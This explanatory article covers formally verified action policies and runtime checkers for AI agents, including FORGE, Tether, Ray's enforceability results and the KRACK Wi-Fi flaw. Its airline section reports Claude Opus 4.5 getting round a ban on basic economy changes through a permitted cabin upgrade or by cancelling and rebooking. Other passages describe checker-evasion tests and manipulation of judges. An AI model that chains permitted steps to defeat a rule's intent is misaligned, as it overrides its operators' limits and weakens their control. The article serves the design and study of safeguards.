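# How capable AI agents could do harm while obeying formally verified rules

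## Verified action policies and the gaps in them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions, such as sending a payment, editing a file or changing a booking. Most current agents consist of a large language model connected to software tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, other software executes the request, and the model receives the result before writing its next request. Language models make mistakes, and they sometimes follow instructions that strangers have planted in documents the model reads, so researchers have looked for limits that hold whatever the model does.

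One such limit is an action policy, a set of formal rules for which actions the agent may take and when. A separate program, the checker, tests each proposed action against the policy and allows or blocks it. Unlike an instruction in the agent's prompt, the checker does not rely on the model to follow the rules. Because the rules are formal, people can also prove things about them. A policy is verified when there is a mathematical proof that it has a stated property under stated assumptions.

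Such a proof can be correct and still leave room for harm, because the rules may permit a course of action that the people who wrote them never considered and would have prohibited. Lawyers and tax authorities have long seen the same problem with people. For AI agents, one of the clearest documented cases involves the terms of a cheap airline ticket.

### What a proof about actions states

The proof is about traces, which are ordered lists of the actions an agent has taken. The order matters because emailing a customer and then opening a confidential file is quite different from opening the file first.

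A proof also needs a specification, a formal statement of the property to be proved or enforced, such as that no confidential material ever reaches an outside address. Specifications for agents are often safety properties in the technical sense, meaning that every violation occurs at a definite point in the trace and nothing later can undo it.

Finally, there is the world model, a formal description of how actions change the world. Without one, a proof can cover only commands and their arguments. Facts about the world, such as that a certain command delivers a message or that the recipient works for a competitor, must be supplied to the proof.

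Given a world model M, an action policy P and a specification S, the guarantee has this form:

> For every trace τ in Permit(P), every outcome that M predicts for τ satisfies S.

Permit(P) is the set of traces that the policy permits. This statement contains no term for the agent, which is its great advantage. The proof covers every permitted trace, whether a careless agent produced it or a brilliant and hostile one, so nobody has to understand how the agent works. But the guarantee then depends entirely on P, M and S, and on the trusted base (the components, such as hardware, compiler and proof checker, that the proof assumes work correctly).

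*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, makes the most ambitious proposal along these lines. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which is built from three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. This certificate may be a full proof or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

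In their sketch for a self-driving car, the specification would be a rulebook with priorities among the rules. The world model would cover the car's own components, other road users, the weather and the road layout, and parts of it would be learned from data. During the drive, monitors in the car would check whether the world model's assumptions still held and switch to a simpler backup system if they did not.

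The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model", so it depends heavily on that model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, and to err where feasible on the side of including too much. Including behaviour that never occurs in the real world is harmless to the proof, since whatever holds for the larger set of behaviours also holds for the smaller. But if the model omits a behaviour that does occur, the proof does not cover it. They also show how uncertainty about the model would affect the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of a thousand steps, that bound is about 37 per cent, and the shortfall comes entirely from the model rather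 than the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Specifications run from level 0, no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything that humans might want in all contexts. The action policies that people write for agents today mostly belong around level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express in a formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that higher levels are hard to reach. Part of their case for worrying about advanced AI is that formal objectives tend to leave "a substantial gap between what was specified and what was intended". People disagree about whether their programme could overcome this for capable, general-purpose agents.

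### A checker in operation

Working systems are more modest than this, and they show what the checker's part of the job involves. In Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, the example is FORGE, a checker for AI agents that first appeared in February 2026. Its policies are in Datalog, a logic language in which rules derive new facts from known ones. Datalog suits the purpose because evaluation always finishes, so that every question to the checker gets an answer. One of their rules reads:

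```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". The rule denies an action that sends something outside the organisation, has been influenced by untrusted material, and carries sensitive data.

To apply a rule like this, the checker needs a record of where an email's contents came from. FORGE therefore builds a graph of events as the agent works. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, with edges to the later events that may depend on it. In the paper's running example, the agent has read a document from an outside vendor and a sensitive internal file, and it now tries to email someone outside. FORGE suspends the call and collects facts about the action and its arguments, the identity on whose behalf the agent is acting, and everything upstream in the graph. That includes the vendor document and the sensitive file,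 so the labels "tainted" and "has secret" pass along the edges to the email, and the rule produces a denial. FORGE blocks the email, and the agent receives an explanation. A denial always overrides a permission, and if the rules produce neither, a default applies.

This gives a guarantee under two conditions, which Palumbo and colleagues state. The first, complete mediation, requires every action relevant to the policy to pass through the checker before it has any external effect. The second, faithful observation, requires the facts supplied to the policy to describe events, dependencies and identities correctly. The guarantee does not cover any channel to the outside world that FORGE does not monitor. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, the few attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written answer,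 which the checker did not cover in that deployment.

Where the conditions hold, the effect is large. In one experiment, a small language model with written instructions not to leak data sent top-secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials. When FORGE enforced its rules, in any of three configurations, the model leaked nothing. Five trials is a small sample, but in the far more numerous AgentDojo runs, FORGE's own policy cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. Its strict rules also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent.

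*FORGE* treats each fact as either true or false. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) also turns the agent's trace into a Datalog program, but it assigns probabilities to the starting facts and propagates them through the rules to the fact the policy checks. In both systems, the rules come from a policy that people fixed beforehand.

FORGE guarantees that the agent's actions comply with P. It does not establish that complying with P leads to acceptable outcomes, which would take a world model, a specification of outcomes and a further proof. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the policy. If the policy leaves out a necessary condition, they write, "runtime enforcement cannot recover the missing intent". They treat getting the policy right as a separate responsibility of its author.

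They also suggest ways to meet that duty. A policy author can ask a language model to translate a written policy into Datalog, then check that every written requirement has at least one formal rule (coverage) and that every formal rule is based on the written text (faithfulness). Further analysis can expose contradictions between rules or surprising conditions under which an action would be allowed. These checks are useful, but the first two compare the formal rules only with the written ones, so they would pass a perfect translation of a bad policy.

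### The airline ticket

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic released a language model, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, a document on its abilities and risks, describes how the model acted as a customer-service agent for a fictional airline. The scenario comes from τ²-bench, a test from the company Sierra in which an agent deals with simulated customers, uses booking tools and must follow a written company policy.

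The policy prohibited changes to basic economy reservations, and the test expected the agent to refuse when customers asked for them. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes found ways around the prohibition, and Anthropic described two of them. In one, the agent cancelled the reservation and booked a new one for the desired dates, reasoning that this was not a "modification". In the other, it relied on a rule that let customers change cabin class even on a basic economy ticket. It upgraded the customer to ordinary economy and then changed the flights, which the policy allowed for that class.

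No formal checker was involved in this test. The policy was ordinary English, and the model was left to follow it. But the cabin-change case translates easily into the kind of rules that FORGE enforces, and doing so shows why formality alone would not have helped. Let Cabin(r, c) be true when c is the cabin class of reservation r at the moment of the check. The relevant rules are then roughly these:

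```
Deny(a)  :- ChangesFlights(a, r), Cabin(r, basic_economy).
Allow(a) :- ChangesFlights(a, r), not Cabin(r, basic_economy).
Allow(a) :- ChangesCabin(a, r), not ChangesFlights(a, r).
```

A customer has a basic economy ticket for Monday but wants to fly on Wednesday. If the agent immediately requests the flight change, the checker determines that the rules forbid it and blocks the request. However, the checker does not block the sequence of actions the agent actually takes.

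| Proposed action | Cabin at the moment of the check | What the rules derive | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change cabin to economy | Basic economy | Allow: the flights stay the same | Economy, Monday |
| Change flights to Wednesday | Economy | Allow: the cabin is not basic economy | Economy, Wednesday |
| Change cabin back (optional) | Economy | Allow: the flights stay the same | Basic economy, Wednesday |

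Every step complies with the rules, so a better checker would also approve each one. With the optional last step, which Anthropic mentions as part of the pattern, the customer ends up on a different flight with the same class of ticket as at the start, which is the change the first rule exists to prevent.

As the test's graders understood it, that rule was meant to ensure that a reservation that starts as basic economy ends with the same flights it started with. This is a property of the whole trace. The rule as written applies only at a single moment, and it depends on the reservation's current cabin, which the agent can change through another permitted action. It would be easy to prove that no agent ever changes the flights on a reservation *while it is in basic economy*, but that proof would be of no use to an airline that wanted the broader guarantee.

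FORGE also formalises this airline's policy, since its evaluation uses τ²-bench. Its published rule denies a flight change when the reservation's cabin is basic economy, while its summary of the policy allows basic economy reservations to receive a cabin upgrade. This appears to be a faithful rendering of the airline's text, so it carries over the problem that was already there.

The model's working notes show that it chose the sequence deliberately. In one example it listed the upgrade and then the change of flights, and concluded, "This would be within policy!" In another, where a customer needed to rebook after a death in the family, it noted that the situation was heartbreaking. Anthropic judged that empathy for customers appeared to drive the behaviour. Nobody had told the model to look for loopholes, yet the behaviour persisted across several versions of the model during training.

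The model also lost marks for this, because the expected answer was a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1 per cent on the original airline tasks and 87.8 per cent on a version that Anthropic had corrected. The difference cannot be attributed to the loopholes alone, because the corrections also fixed other faults in the tasks and their grading. Two older Claude models also gained from the corrections, one by nearly fifteen points.

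When Anthropic reworded the policy to state that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, not just direct modification, the loophole behaviour disappeared. Anthropic gave no figures for this test, so it is hard to say how reliable the remedy would be over many thousands of conversations. The result does fit the rest of the account, in which the model was trying to stay within the rules as it read them.

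A formal checker could not use that remedy as written, because it cannot apply a sentence about intent. Someone would have to turn "any path" into conditions on the trace. This is fairly simple for the cabin change, where the checker could deny a change of flights on any reservation that had ever been in basic economy. But that rule would also block a customer who had paid for an upgrade for other reasons and later needed another flight. Cancelling and rebooking is harder. The policy's author would have to define when a new booking counts as the same trip, including whether it still does if the destination changes or the trip is delayed by a month.

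### What counts as a gap

The airline case gives the pattern for a general definition. Let F be the set of traces that the authors of a policy would have forbidden had they foreseen them. The gap is the overlap between these and the traces that the policy permits:

> Gap = Permit(P) ∩ F

F is harder to determine than Permit(P), which has an exact definition that lets a computer work out whether any given trace belongs to it. F depends entirely on the judgement of the authors, who may never have considered the trace in question and may disagree once they do. Analysing the formal rules alone therefore cannot certify that a gap is empty. Someone has to look at the permitted traces, or at a description of them, and say whether they are acceptable.

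The definition also helps locate the fault when a verified policy has a gap. The proof establishes that every outcome M predicts for a permitted trace satisfies S. If a permitted trace still belongs to F, and the trusted base has worked as assumed, then either M predicted the outcome correctly and it satisfies S even though the authors would not accept it, or M did not predict the outcome. The airline case is of the first kind, because the booking system behaved as expected.

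Several other failures look similar but call for different remedies. An agent breaks a rule when it attempts something outside Permit(P). Checkers are designed to stop this, and in the 600 airline trials that Palumbo and colleagues ran with enforcement on, FORGE blocked three attempts to directly change the flights on a basic economy ticket. An agent might also disable the checker or act through a channel that the checker does not cover. Such an action bypasses the rules without being permitted by them, and the remedy is better security around the checker.

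A bug in the checker differs from a gap in the policy because the policy forbids the action, but the checker permits it by mistake. FORGE has a known weakness of this kind. If monitored software starts several tasks at once, the checker may evaluate an action before all the relevant events are in the graph, and so miss one that would have led to a denial. Repairing the checker fixes the bug without changing the policy, but it can't close a gap, because even a checker that works perfectly will permit a harmful trace that the policy allows.

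The distinction from reward hacking is less clear. The term usually means that an optimizer, anything that searches many options for the one that scores best on its objective, gets a high score in a way the score's designers did not intend. The airline agent was not reward hacking by that standard, because its ingenuity lowered its score. But usage varies, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, which announced the model, defines reward hacking as gaming "rules or objectives" in unintended ways and says that clever paths around intended constraints could count in other contexts. A clearer distinction is that reward hacking is something an agent does in relation to a score, whereas a gap is a feature of a policy and exists whether or not any agent uses it.

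A gap also exists regardless of what the agent understood or intended. NIST, the US standards institute, takes a similar approach to cheating in tests of AI agents. Cheating can include solutions that break no explicit rule, and NIST does not try to determine whether a model knew, or should have known, that a solution went against the task's implicit expectations. It treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate question.

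### Whether anyone was harmed

The case involved no real airline or passenger. If it had been real, the customer would have been better off, or at least would have got what they asked for at a price they accepted. The airline might not have minded the upgrade much, because it would have collected the fare difference. It would presumably have minded more if the customer had then moved back down to basic economy and received a refund, because it would have given away flexibility that it normally charges for.

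Anthropic has described the episode in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the system card, Anthropic presented it as a departure from the spirit of instructions and advised businesses to write their policies precisely enough to close loopholes. In the launch announcement, Anthropic called the same cabin-change route "insightful (and legitimate)" and an example of the problem solving that customers value. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a later guide for engineers, says that the model "failed" the test as written but found a better solution for the user. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asked whom the model was supposed to be aligned to.

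The definition of a gap partly answers this, because it depends on what the policy's writers intended. Their intention is uncertain, since the best evidence of it is that their graders expected a refusal, and the grading in this family of tests has been unreliable. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks in the airline section of the original τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. Sierra has since adopted corrections from users of the benchmark, in a version that Barres, one of its developers, dates to March 2026. It is quite possible that a real airline, shown the upgrade route, would have allowed it and taken the money. In that case the trace would not belong to F, so there would have been no gap, and the test's answer key would be wrong.

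A gap in a policy may harm no one, and a trace can be harmful without lying in a gap, because the people who wrote the policy may accept an outcome that hurts somebody else. Whether they would have forbidden a trace is therefore a separate question from who is worse off for it. The airline case is useful mainly because its mechanism is plain and its stakes are low. In a policy that governs payments or medical records, the same mechanism would make the question of who is worse off much more pressing.

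### Where gaps come from

Gaps in verified action policies have four main sources. First, some of what policy writers want to forbid cannot be expressed as a formal rule, or cannot be enforced by a program that watches actions as they happen; "harm" is the usual example. Second, some harmful effects fall outside the world model, so the proof can hold even though the agent does damage. Third, some rules differ slightly from what their writers intended. A ban on modifying a ticket, for example, still lets an agent get the same result through any action not labeled as modification. Fourth, some policies judge each step separately, so an agent can take a series of permitted steps whose combined result the policy would have refused as a single request.

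## What a checker can and cannot enforce

There are policies that no checker can enforce, however carefully people write the rules. When a checker evaluates an action, it has a record of what the agent has done so far, but no information about what the agent will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Computer scientists have worked out fairly exactly which policies this makes unenforceable.

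### Why only safety properties

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers mechanisms, such as firewalls and most operating-system access controls, that observe a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. It shows that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. For a policy to be enforceable this way, it must be possible to judge each run of the program without comparing it with other runs. Later events must not be able to repair a violation, because the program might stop before they happen. And every violation must show up after finitely many steps, because otherwise the mechanism could wait forever without acting.

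One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. In the first, the monitor allows everything. Once the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second, where it stops the program at any attempt to send.

A monitor can enforce only safety properties, and not quite all of them. For example, a rule might limit how many seconds anyone may wait for a shared resource. This is a safety property because each violation occurs at a definite moment, but no monitor can prevent the violation, because time keeps passing after the program is stopped. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, a monitor can enforce it, since a stopped program takes no more steps.

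That remedy also shows how little a safety property may require. Schneider describes a policy that forbids a seller who has taken a customer's payment from doing anything except delivering the service. A monitor can enforce this policy, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. The customer would want a guarantee that payment leads to service, which is not a safety property.

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analysed more powerful monitors, which can also suppress an action without stopping the program, or insert extra actions. Such a monitor can enforce some policies that are not safety properties, for example by holding back a payment until a matching confirmation arrives. But this works only if the monitor can delay an action and carry it out later.

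Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studied agents whose actions take effect immediately and cannot be undone. The checker may allow an action, block it or substitute another. It must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets through never violate the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be transparent, meaning that it changes nothing when the agent's proposals comply. Ray proves that a checker can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and the checker has enough memory to recognise each action that would violate it. The theorem assumes that the checker receives correct answers to any factual questions in the rules.

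Half of the proof constructs a checker. This checker keeps whatever summary of the history it needs to apply the policy, and it blocks an action only if no later actions could then make the trace satisfy the policy.

The other half of the proof shows that a checker can enforce only safety properties. If a policy is not a safety property, some infinite trace violates it even though every finite prefix of that trace could still be extended into a compliant one. Suppose the agent proposes this trace one action at a time. At every step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, are also the beginning of some compliant trace. Transparency requires the checker to leave compliant traces alone, so it must allow the action. The checker therefore lets the whole violating trace through and is not sound.

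Ray's written definition of soundness is slightly too weak for this argument. Under that definition, a trace violates the policy only if, after some finite part of it, no continuation could satisfy the policy. The trace in the proof has no such part. Read literally, the definition implies that a checker that allows everything enforces the rule that every payment is eventually confirmed. The theorem holds if soundness also excludes infinite traces that break the policy. Ray uses the term in this stronger sense when discussing examples, and the corrected theorem agrees with Schneider's result.

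### An assistant that sends email and money

Ray's running example is an assistant that can send email and transfer money for its user. One of its rules is a daily cap c on transfers to each recipient. The checker keeps a running total for every pair of recipient k and day d, and it allows a transfer of amount v only if

> spent(k, d) + v ≤ c.

If an agent may send any one person at most £500 a day and has already sent someone £300 and £150 today, it can send them another £50 but not another £100. A checker can enforce this rule exactly, blocking only the transfers that would exceed the cap. It must get the date from a trusted clock, not from the agent. A rule that the agent sends nothing after the user revokes its access is even easier to enforce, because the checker only has to remember whether the user has revoked it.

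Suppose the user wants every payment to be confirmed eventually. When the agent proposes a payment, the checker has to allow or block it immediately. Blocking it may obstruct an agent that was about to send the confirmation, while allowing it means the money is sent and the agent may never confirm. However long the confirmation is missing, the checker can't conclude that the rule has been broken, because the agent could still send it.

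If a checker can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed, the policy's author can choose a similar safety property instead. The checker could enforce a rule that requires confirmation before payment, or one that bans a second payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed. But the second rule lets an agent leave one payment unconfirmed forever, which the user wanted to forbid. So replacing an unenforceable policy with an enforceable one can allow unwanted behavior, even when the author understands both policies.

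The assistant must also never email personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list. This is a safety property, since the violation occurs when the email goes out. But the checker cannot look up whether a message contains personal information. A judge, typically another language model, has to estimate this, and it will miss some violations and raise some false alarms. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that any given body of information has a best possible trade-off between the two errors. Combining several judges that use the same information cannot improve on it.

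A checker set to miss few violations can block most harmless instructions. Ray had 23 language models score 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, of which 35 were violations. When Ray set the threshold for one model, Gemma-2-9B, to miss at most 10 per cent of violations, it missed about 1 per cent but blocked 78 per cent of the harmless instructions. With a target of 5 per cent, the calibration procedure made every model block everything. That reflects the small number of violations available for calibration more than the quality of the models. The models also saw only the instructions, without the surrounding context that a deployed checker might have.

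Ray also gives a guarantee for fallible judges, but it is much weaker than the one for the cap. Over a run of H steps, a judge calibrated to miss at most a share δ/H of violations at each step keeps the probability of an unsafe run below δ. This assumes that the violations in use resemble those in the calibration set. If an adversary can alter what the judge reads, and so raise the miss rate by up to η at any threshold, the bound becomes

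> P(unsafe run) ≤ min{1, δ + Hη}.

If the target is 1 per cent and the miss rate rises by 5 percentage points, the bound for a run of 20 steps reaches 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. In Ray's tests, one short insertion raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next, so tests on recorded runs may be misleading. Ray reran 389 tasks with and without one of the judges in place. An attack succeeded only without the judge in 34 tasks, and only with it in 5.

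### What analysis can settle in advance

A policy's author might reasonably ask whether the rules can ever block anything, since something has gone wrong if they can't. Ray proves that this question is undecidable for a sufficiently rich policy language, which means no program can answer it correctly for every policy.

Two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero are enough for a policy to imitate any computer program. Ray constructs a policy in which each action by the agent advances the imitated program by one step, and the forbidden state is reached when that program halts. Deciding whether the policy ever blocks an action therefore means deciding whether the program ever halts, which no general method can do. Enforcing the policy is still easy, because the checker only has to update two numbers as the agent acts.

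Ray also identifies a useful class of policies for which the question is decidable. In these policies, counters only go up, and rules compare a counter only with fixed numbers, never with another counter. Some counters belong to a single key, such as a recipient, and a fixed set may be shared. Deciding the question takes memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the policy, but the time may grow exponentially.

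Two simplifications make this possible. A total that has passed its cap never comes back down, so all values above the cap can be treated as one, and a cap of £500 in whole pounds needs only 502 values. Each recipient also has a separate counter under the same rules, so a per-recipient cap can be analysed by considering only one recipient. The class includes spending caps, rate limits, revocation and rules that require a login before access. It excludes budgets that refunds could replenish, because their counters would have to go down.

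### Properties of sets of traces

Some requirements fail Schneider's condition that each trace can be judged on its own. Clarkson and Schneider called these hyperproperties in 2010. A hyperproperty defines which sets of traces are acceptable, rather than which individual traces are, as an ordinary property does. The standard example is that confidential information should not influence what outsiders can observe.

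Suppose an agent reads a confidential file that records whether a merger will go ahead, and then publishes the date of a staff meeting. Consider two possible agents:

| Merger going ahead? | Dates agent A might publish | Date agent B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Tuesday or Wednesday | Tuesday |
| No | Tuesday or Wednesday | Wednesday |

If agent A chooses its date without regard to the merger, an outsider learns nothing from it. Anyone who knows how agent B behaves can infer the secret from B's date. But both agents can produce the same trace, in which the merger is going ahead and the agent publishes "Tuesday". A checker that observes this trace cannot tell whether the agent leaked the secret, because that depends on what the agent would have published if the file had been different.

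The table also shows that removing traces from a harmless set can produce a leak, a strange feature of hyperproperties that Schneider points out for information flow. Agent A's four traces are harmless as a set, but agent B has only two of them and leaks. This never happens with a safety property, because removing some of the permitted traces cannot make the remaining ones bad.

A proof about the agent's own program could cover all of its possible traces, but it would require analysing the agent, which a checker was supposed to make unnecessary. The usual alternative is to enforce a stricter safety property that rules out the leak, such as forbidding the agent to publish anything once it has read the file. This prevents the leak but also stops agent A from announcing a harmless meeting. FORGE's labels for sensitive and untrusted material involve the same compromise, and much of the engineering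 in later checkers aims to block fewer harmless actions.

### Tether

Google DeepMind's *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) has some of the strongest proofs so far for a checker of AI agents. It is designed for coding agents that type commands into a terminal. The text of a command is a poor guide to its effects, because a command may run a script whose contents determine which files it reads and which computers it contacts. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds its network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into eleven abstract actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the policy permits all the command's actions, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

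Every file and network address carries a security label with two parts. One part records confidentiality, on the scale Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, and the other records whether the data are Trusted or Untrusted. The agent's working context has a label as well. When data from two sources mix, the result takes the more restrictive value on each scale. Writing ⊔ for this combination, two of the rules for updating labels are roughly:

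> Reading file *f*: context label becomes context ⊔ label(*f*)
>
> Writing to file *f*: label(*f*) becomes label(*f*) ⊔ context

Copying a file passes its label to the copy without changing the agent's context label. In the paper's example, Tether lets an agent upload a public status report to an outside site, but denies the same command once the report contains data from a sensitive inventory, because the label follows the data. This holds however many intermediate files the data passes through.

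Sistla and colleagues tested a policy with 24 rules and proved seven invariants about it in Lean, a language whose proof checker verifies every step of a proof. An invariant is a statement that remains true throughout every permitted trace.

| Invariant | What it guarantees on every permitted trace |
|---|---|
| No secret access | Secret data never enter the agent's context, if the context held none at the start |
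| No tainted escalation | The agent cannot gain higher privileges after observing sensitive, secret or untrusted data |
| System integrity | The agent cannot alter protected system files, apart from listed exemptions |
| No tainted protected edits | After observing such data, the agent cannot alter any protected file except caches |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stay local, and sensitive data reach only local hosts and the application's services |
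| Host blocklist | No data go to a listed host |
| Host allowlist | Where a task has an allowlist, the agent contacts only local hosts, the application's services and declared hosts |

These guarantees hold for traces of any length because the proofs use induction. For example, the confidentiality label of the agent's context starts at Sensitive or below. Only two actions can raise it, reading a resource and receiving data from the network, and the policy denies both when the source is labelled Secret. Combining two labels that are at most Sensitive gives a label that is at most Sensitive, so if the context is at most Sensitive before a permitted action, it still is afterwards. The full invariant also covers how the data move, so its proof must show that the labels stay accurate as they do.

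Sistla and colleagues assume an adversary who controls the agent and knows the whole policy, but cannot alter the monitor or its rules. Knowing the policy does not weaken the theorem, which already covers every permitted trace, but it could help the agent find permitted traces that the invariants do not exclude.

The proofs do not cover the initial file labels or the translation from system calls to abstract actions. People set the initial labels for each task, and the checker does not protect a secret file that someone has labelled Public. The translation is part of the trusted base, along with the operating system and the tracing software. Sistla and colleagues tested it with randomly generated workflows whose correct result they knew, and with an AI agent instructed to get past the checker. The tests exposed faults, and after repairs the agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero.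 This is good evidence that the translation works, though it is not a proof.

The main evaluation replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, one for system administration and one for software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 of the harmful runs that were in scope and raised false alarms on 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7 per cent. On the same runs, Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, caught 91.6 per cent of the harmful ones and raised false alarms on 9.7 per cent of the harmless ones. When Auto Mode was given Tether's policy in writing, its false alarm rate fell to 3.5 per cent, below Tether's, but it caught only 89.2 per cent of the harmful runs.

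The perfect score of zero misses in 344 runs would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 1 per cent, even if the runs were a fresh random sample. They were not entirely fresh, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by testing it on benchmark traces. The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use than their percentage suggests. If one run in a thousand were harmful, there would be about 47 false alarms for every real one.

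"In scope" is also a substantial restriction, covering only runs in which every action took place in the foreground and Tether could capture and model it. This excludes runs with background processes or database operations, and runs the researchers could not replay. Tether can block all background processes and databases. Sistla and colleagues show that this policy would intercept many of the excluded runs, but harmless software work also depends on background processes and databases.

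No change to the tracing would catch what Sistla and colleagues call semantic attacks, in which the harm lies in the meaning of what the agent writes. For example, the agent might make a malicious change to code that it has permission to edit. The files, labels and destinations are all in order, so the attack violates none of the seven invariants. They report that 28.2 per cent of runs on one benchmark and 22.1 per cent on the other need their content inspected, although it is unclear whether these are shares of all runs or only of those left out of the main test. They conclude that no formal monitor can prevent such attacks without giving up usefulness. They suggest adding a language model to classify the content, with a guarantee that holds only if the classifier is right. This again relies on a fallible judge, with the error rates and vulnerability to manipulation that Ray measured.

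### Errors in turning plain language into rules

Even where a requirement is enforceable, someone has to write it down correctly. Schneider's seemingly simple ban on sending after reading works only if the formal term "send" includes every way of sending a message, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". Finding them all requires detailed knowledge of the system. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from the formal rules and looking for surprises, much as the Tether researchers did with their invariants. This method can expose only the mistakes somebody thinks to check for.

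Writing formal rules is slow, expert work, so people are tempted to leave it to language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents, and identifies translating natural language into formal rules as the main bottleneck. It cites results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which a model turns a description of a planning problem into a formal planning language. Without examples or extra training, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced valid syntax 96.1 per cent of the time, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations meant the same as the reference answer. The best model with extra training reached 34.2 per cent.

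GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so these percentages are probably a poor guide to what the best systems can do now. The benchmark also tests planning problems rather than action policies, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine principal claims the lowest rating for certainty. The distinction between the two scores should still apply to newer models. Software can check syntax automatically, but checking meaning requires an independent statement of what the author intended. A benchmark's reference answer provides that statement, but the author of a new policy usually has no equivalent. If a rule is well-formed but mistaken, a verifier can report that no violation exists, which Dantas and colleagues call false assurance.

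One response is to give the language model less to translate. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model break a user's request into small factual questions and answer the ones that software cannot answer directly from the agent's records. The model also writes the formal rules that combine the answers, and a logic solver then applies them. In the paper's tests, the resulting verdicts matched those of a panel of three leading models more often than did the verdicts of a single language model judging the whole run.

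Their introductory example shows how easily a formal rule can still differ from what the user asked for. A user asks for a trip to Paris and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The formal rule requires only that the check-in date be on or after the arrival date. It correctly rejects the example's booking, where the hotel starts on 15 March and the flight arrives on the 16th. But if the agent booked a hotel from the 18th, the solver would prove that the booking complied, even though the traveller would have nowhere to stay for two nights.

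## How verified software has failed outside its proofs

A rule can express exactly what its author meant and still fail to prevent harm, because the real system can do things that the proof's model of the world omits. These are called *unmodelled behaviour*. Verified policies for AI agents are too recent to have much of a record of such failures, but programmers have been proving properties of ordinary software for decades. When some of that software failed, researchers often worked out which assumption had been false.

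### Two proofs about Wi-Fi

For many years, most Wi-Fi connections have relied on a security protocol called WPA2. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages, called the handshake, to derive a fresh secret key. An encryption protocol then uses that key to scramble each packet of data. A 2005 proof showed that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker alters and replays messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is secure as long as no two packets use the same packet number with the same key.

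The condition about packet numbers is essential. From the key k and the packet number n, a device computes a string of bits s(k, n). It combines this with the message m by exclusive-or, written ⊕, which flips each bit of the message where the string has a 1. If two messages use the same number, their encrypted versions satisfy

> c₁ ⊕ c₂ = (m₁ ⊕ s(k, n)) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s(k, n)) = m₁ ⊕ m₂.

The secret string cancels out, so anyone who knows one message can work out the other.

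Devices avoid repeats by counting packets upwards, and they restart the count whenever they install a key. This is safe if the key is new. But the standard allowed a device to reinstall a key it was already using, and an attacker within radio range could trigger this. The count then restarted, and the attacker could decrypt or replay traffic. The flaw went unnoticed for more than a decade, until Vanhoef and Piessens discovered it in 2017 (*Release the Kraken*, 2018). Because the flaw was in the standard, every implementation was vulnerable to some variant of the attack.

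Both proofs were correct. The attacker never learned the key, so the theorem about the handshake still held, and the theorem about encryption had never covered repeated numbers. Vanhoef's slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), summarize the problem as "The combination was not proven secure!" and add that the proofs did not model the resending of lost messages. In *Falling through the KRACKs*, a post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, the cryptographer Matthew Green puts some of the blame on the IEEE, which publishes the standard. Outside researchers had trouble obtaining the standard, and it described the handshake in scattered pseudocode with no formal description of its states.

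Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures in 2017, and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers bypassed both their own countermeasures and the IEEE's, partly through a power-saving mode that might seem unrelated to security. They proposed better countermeasures and called for a formal model of the standard.

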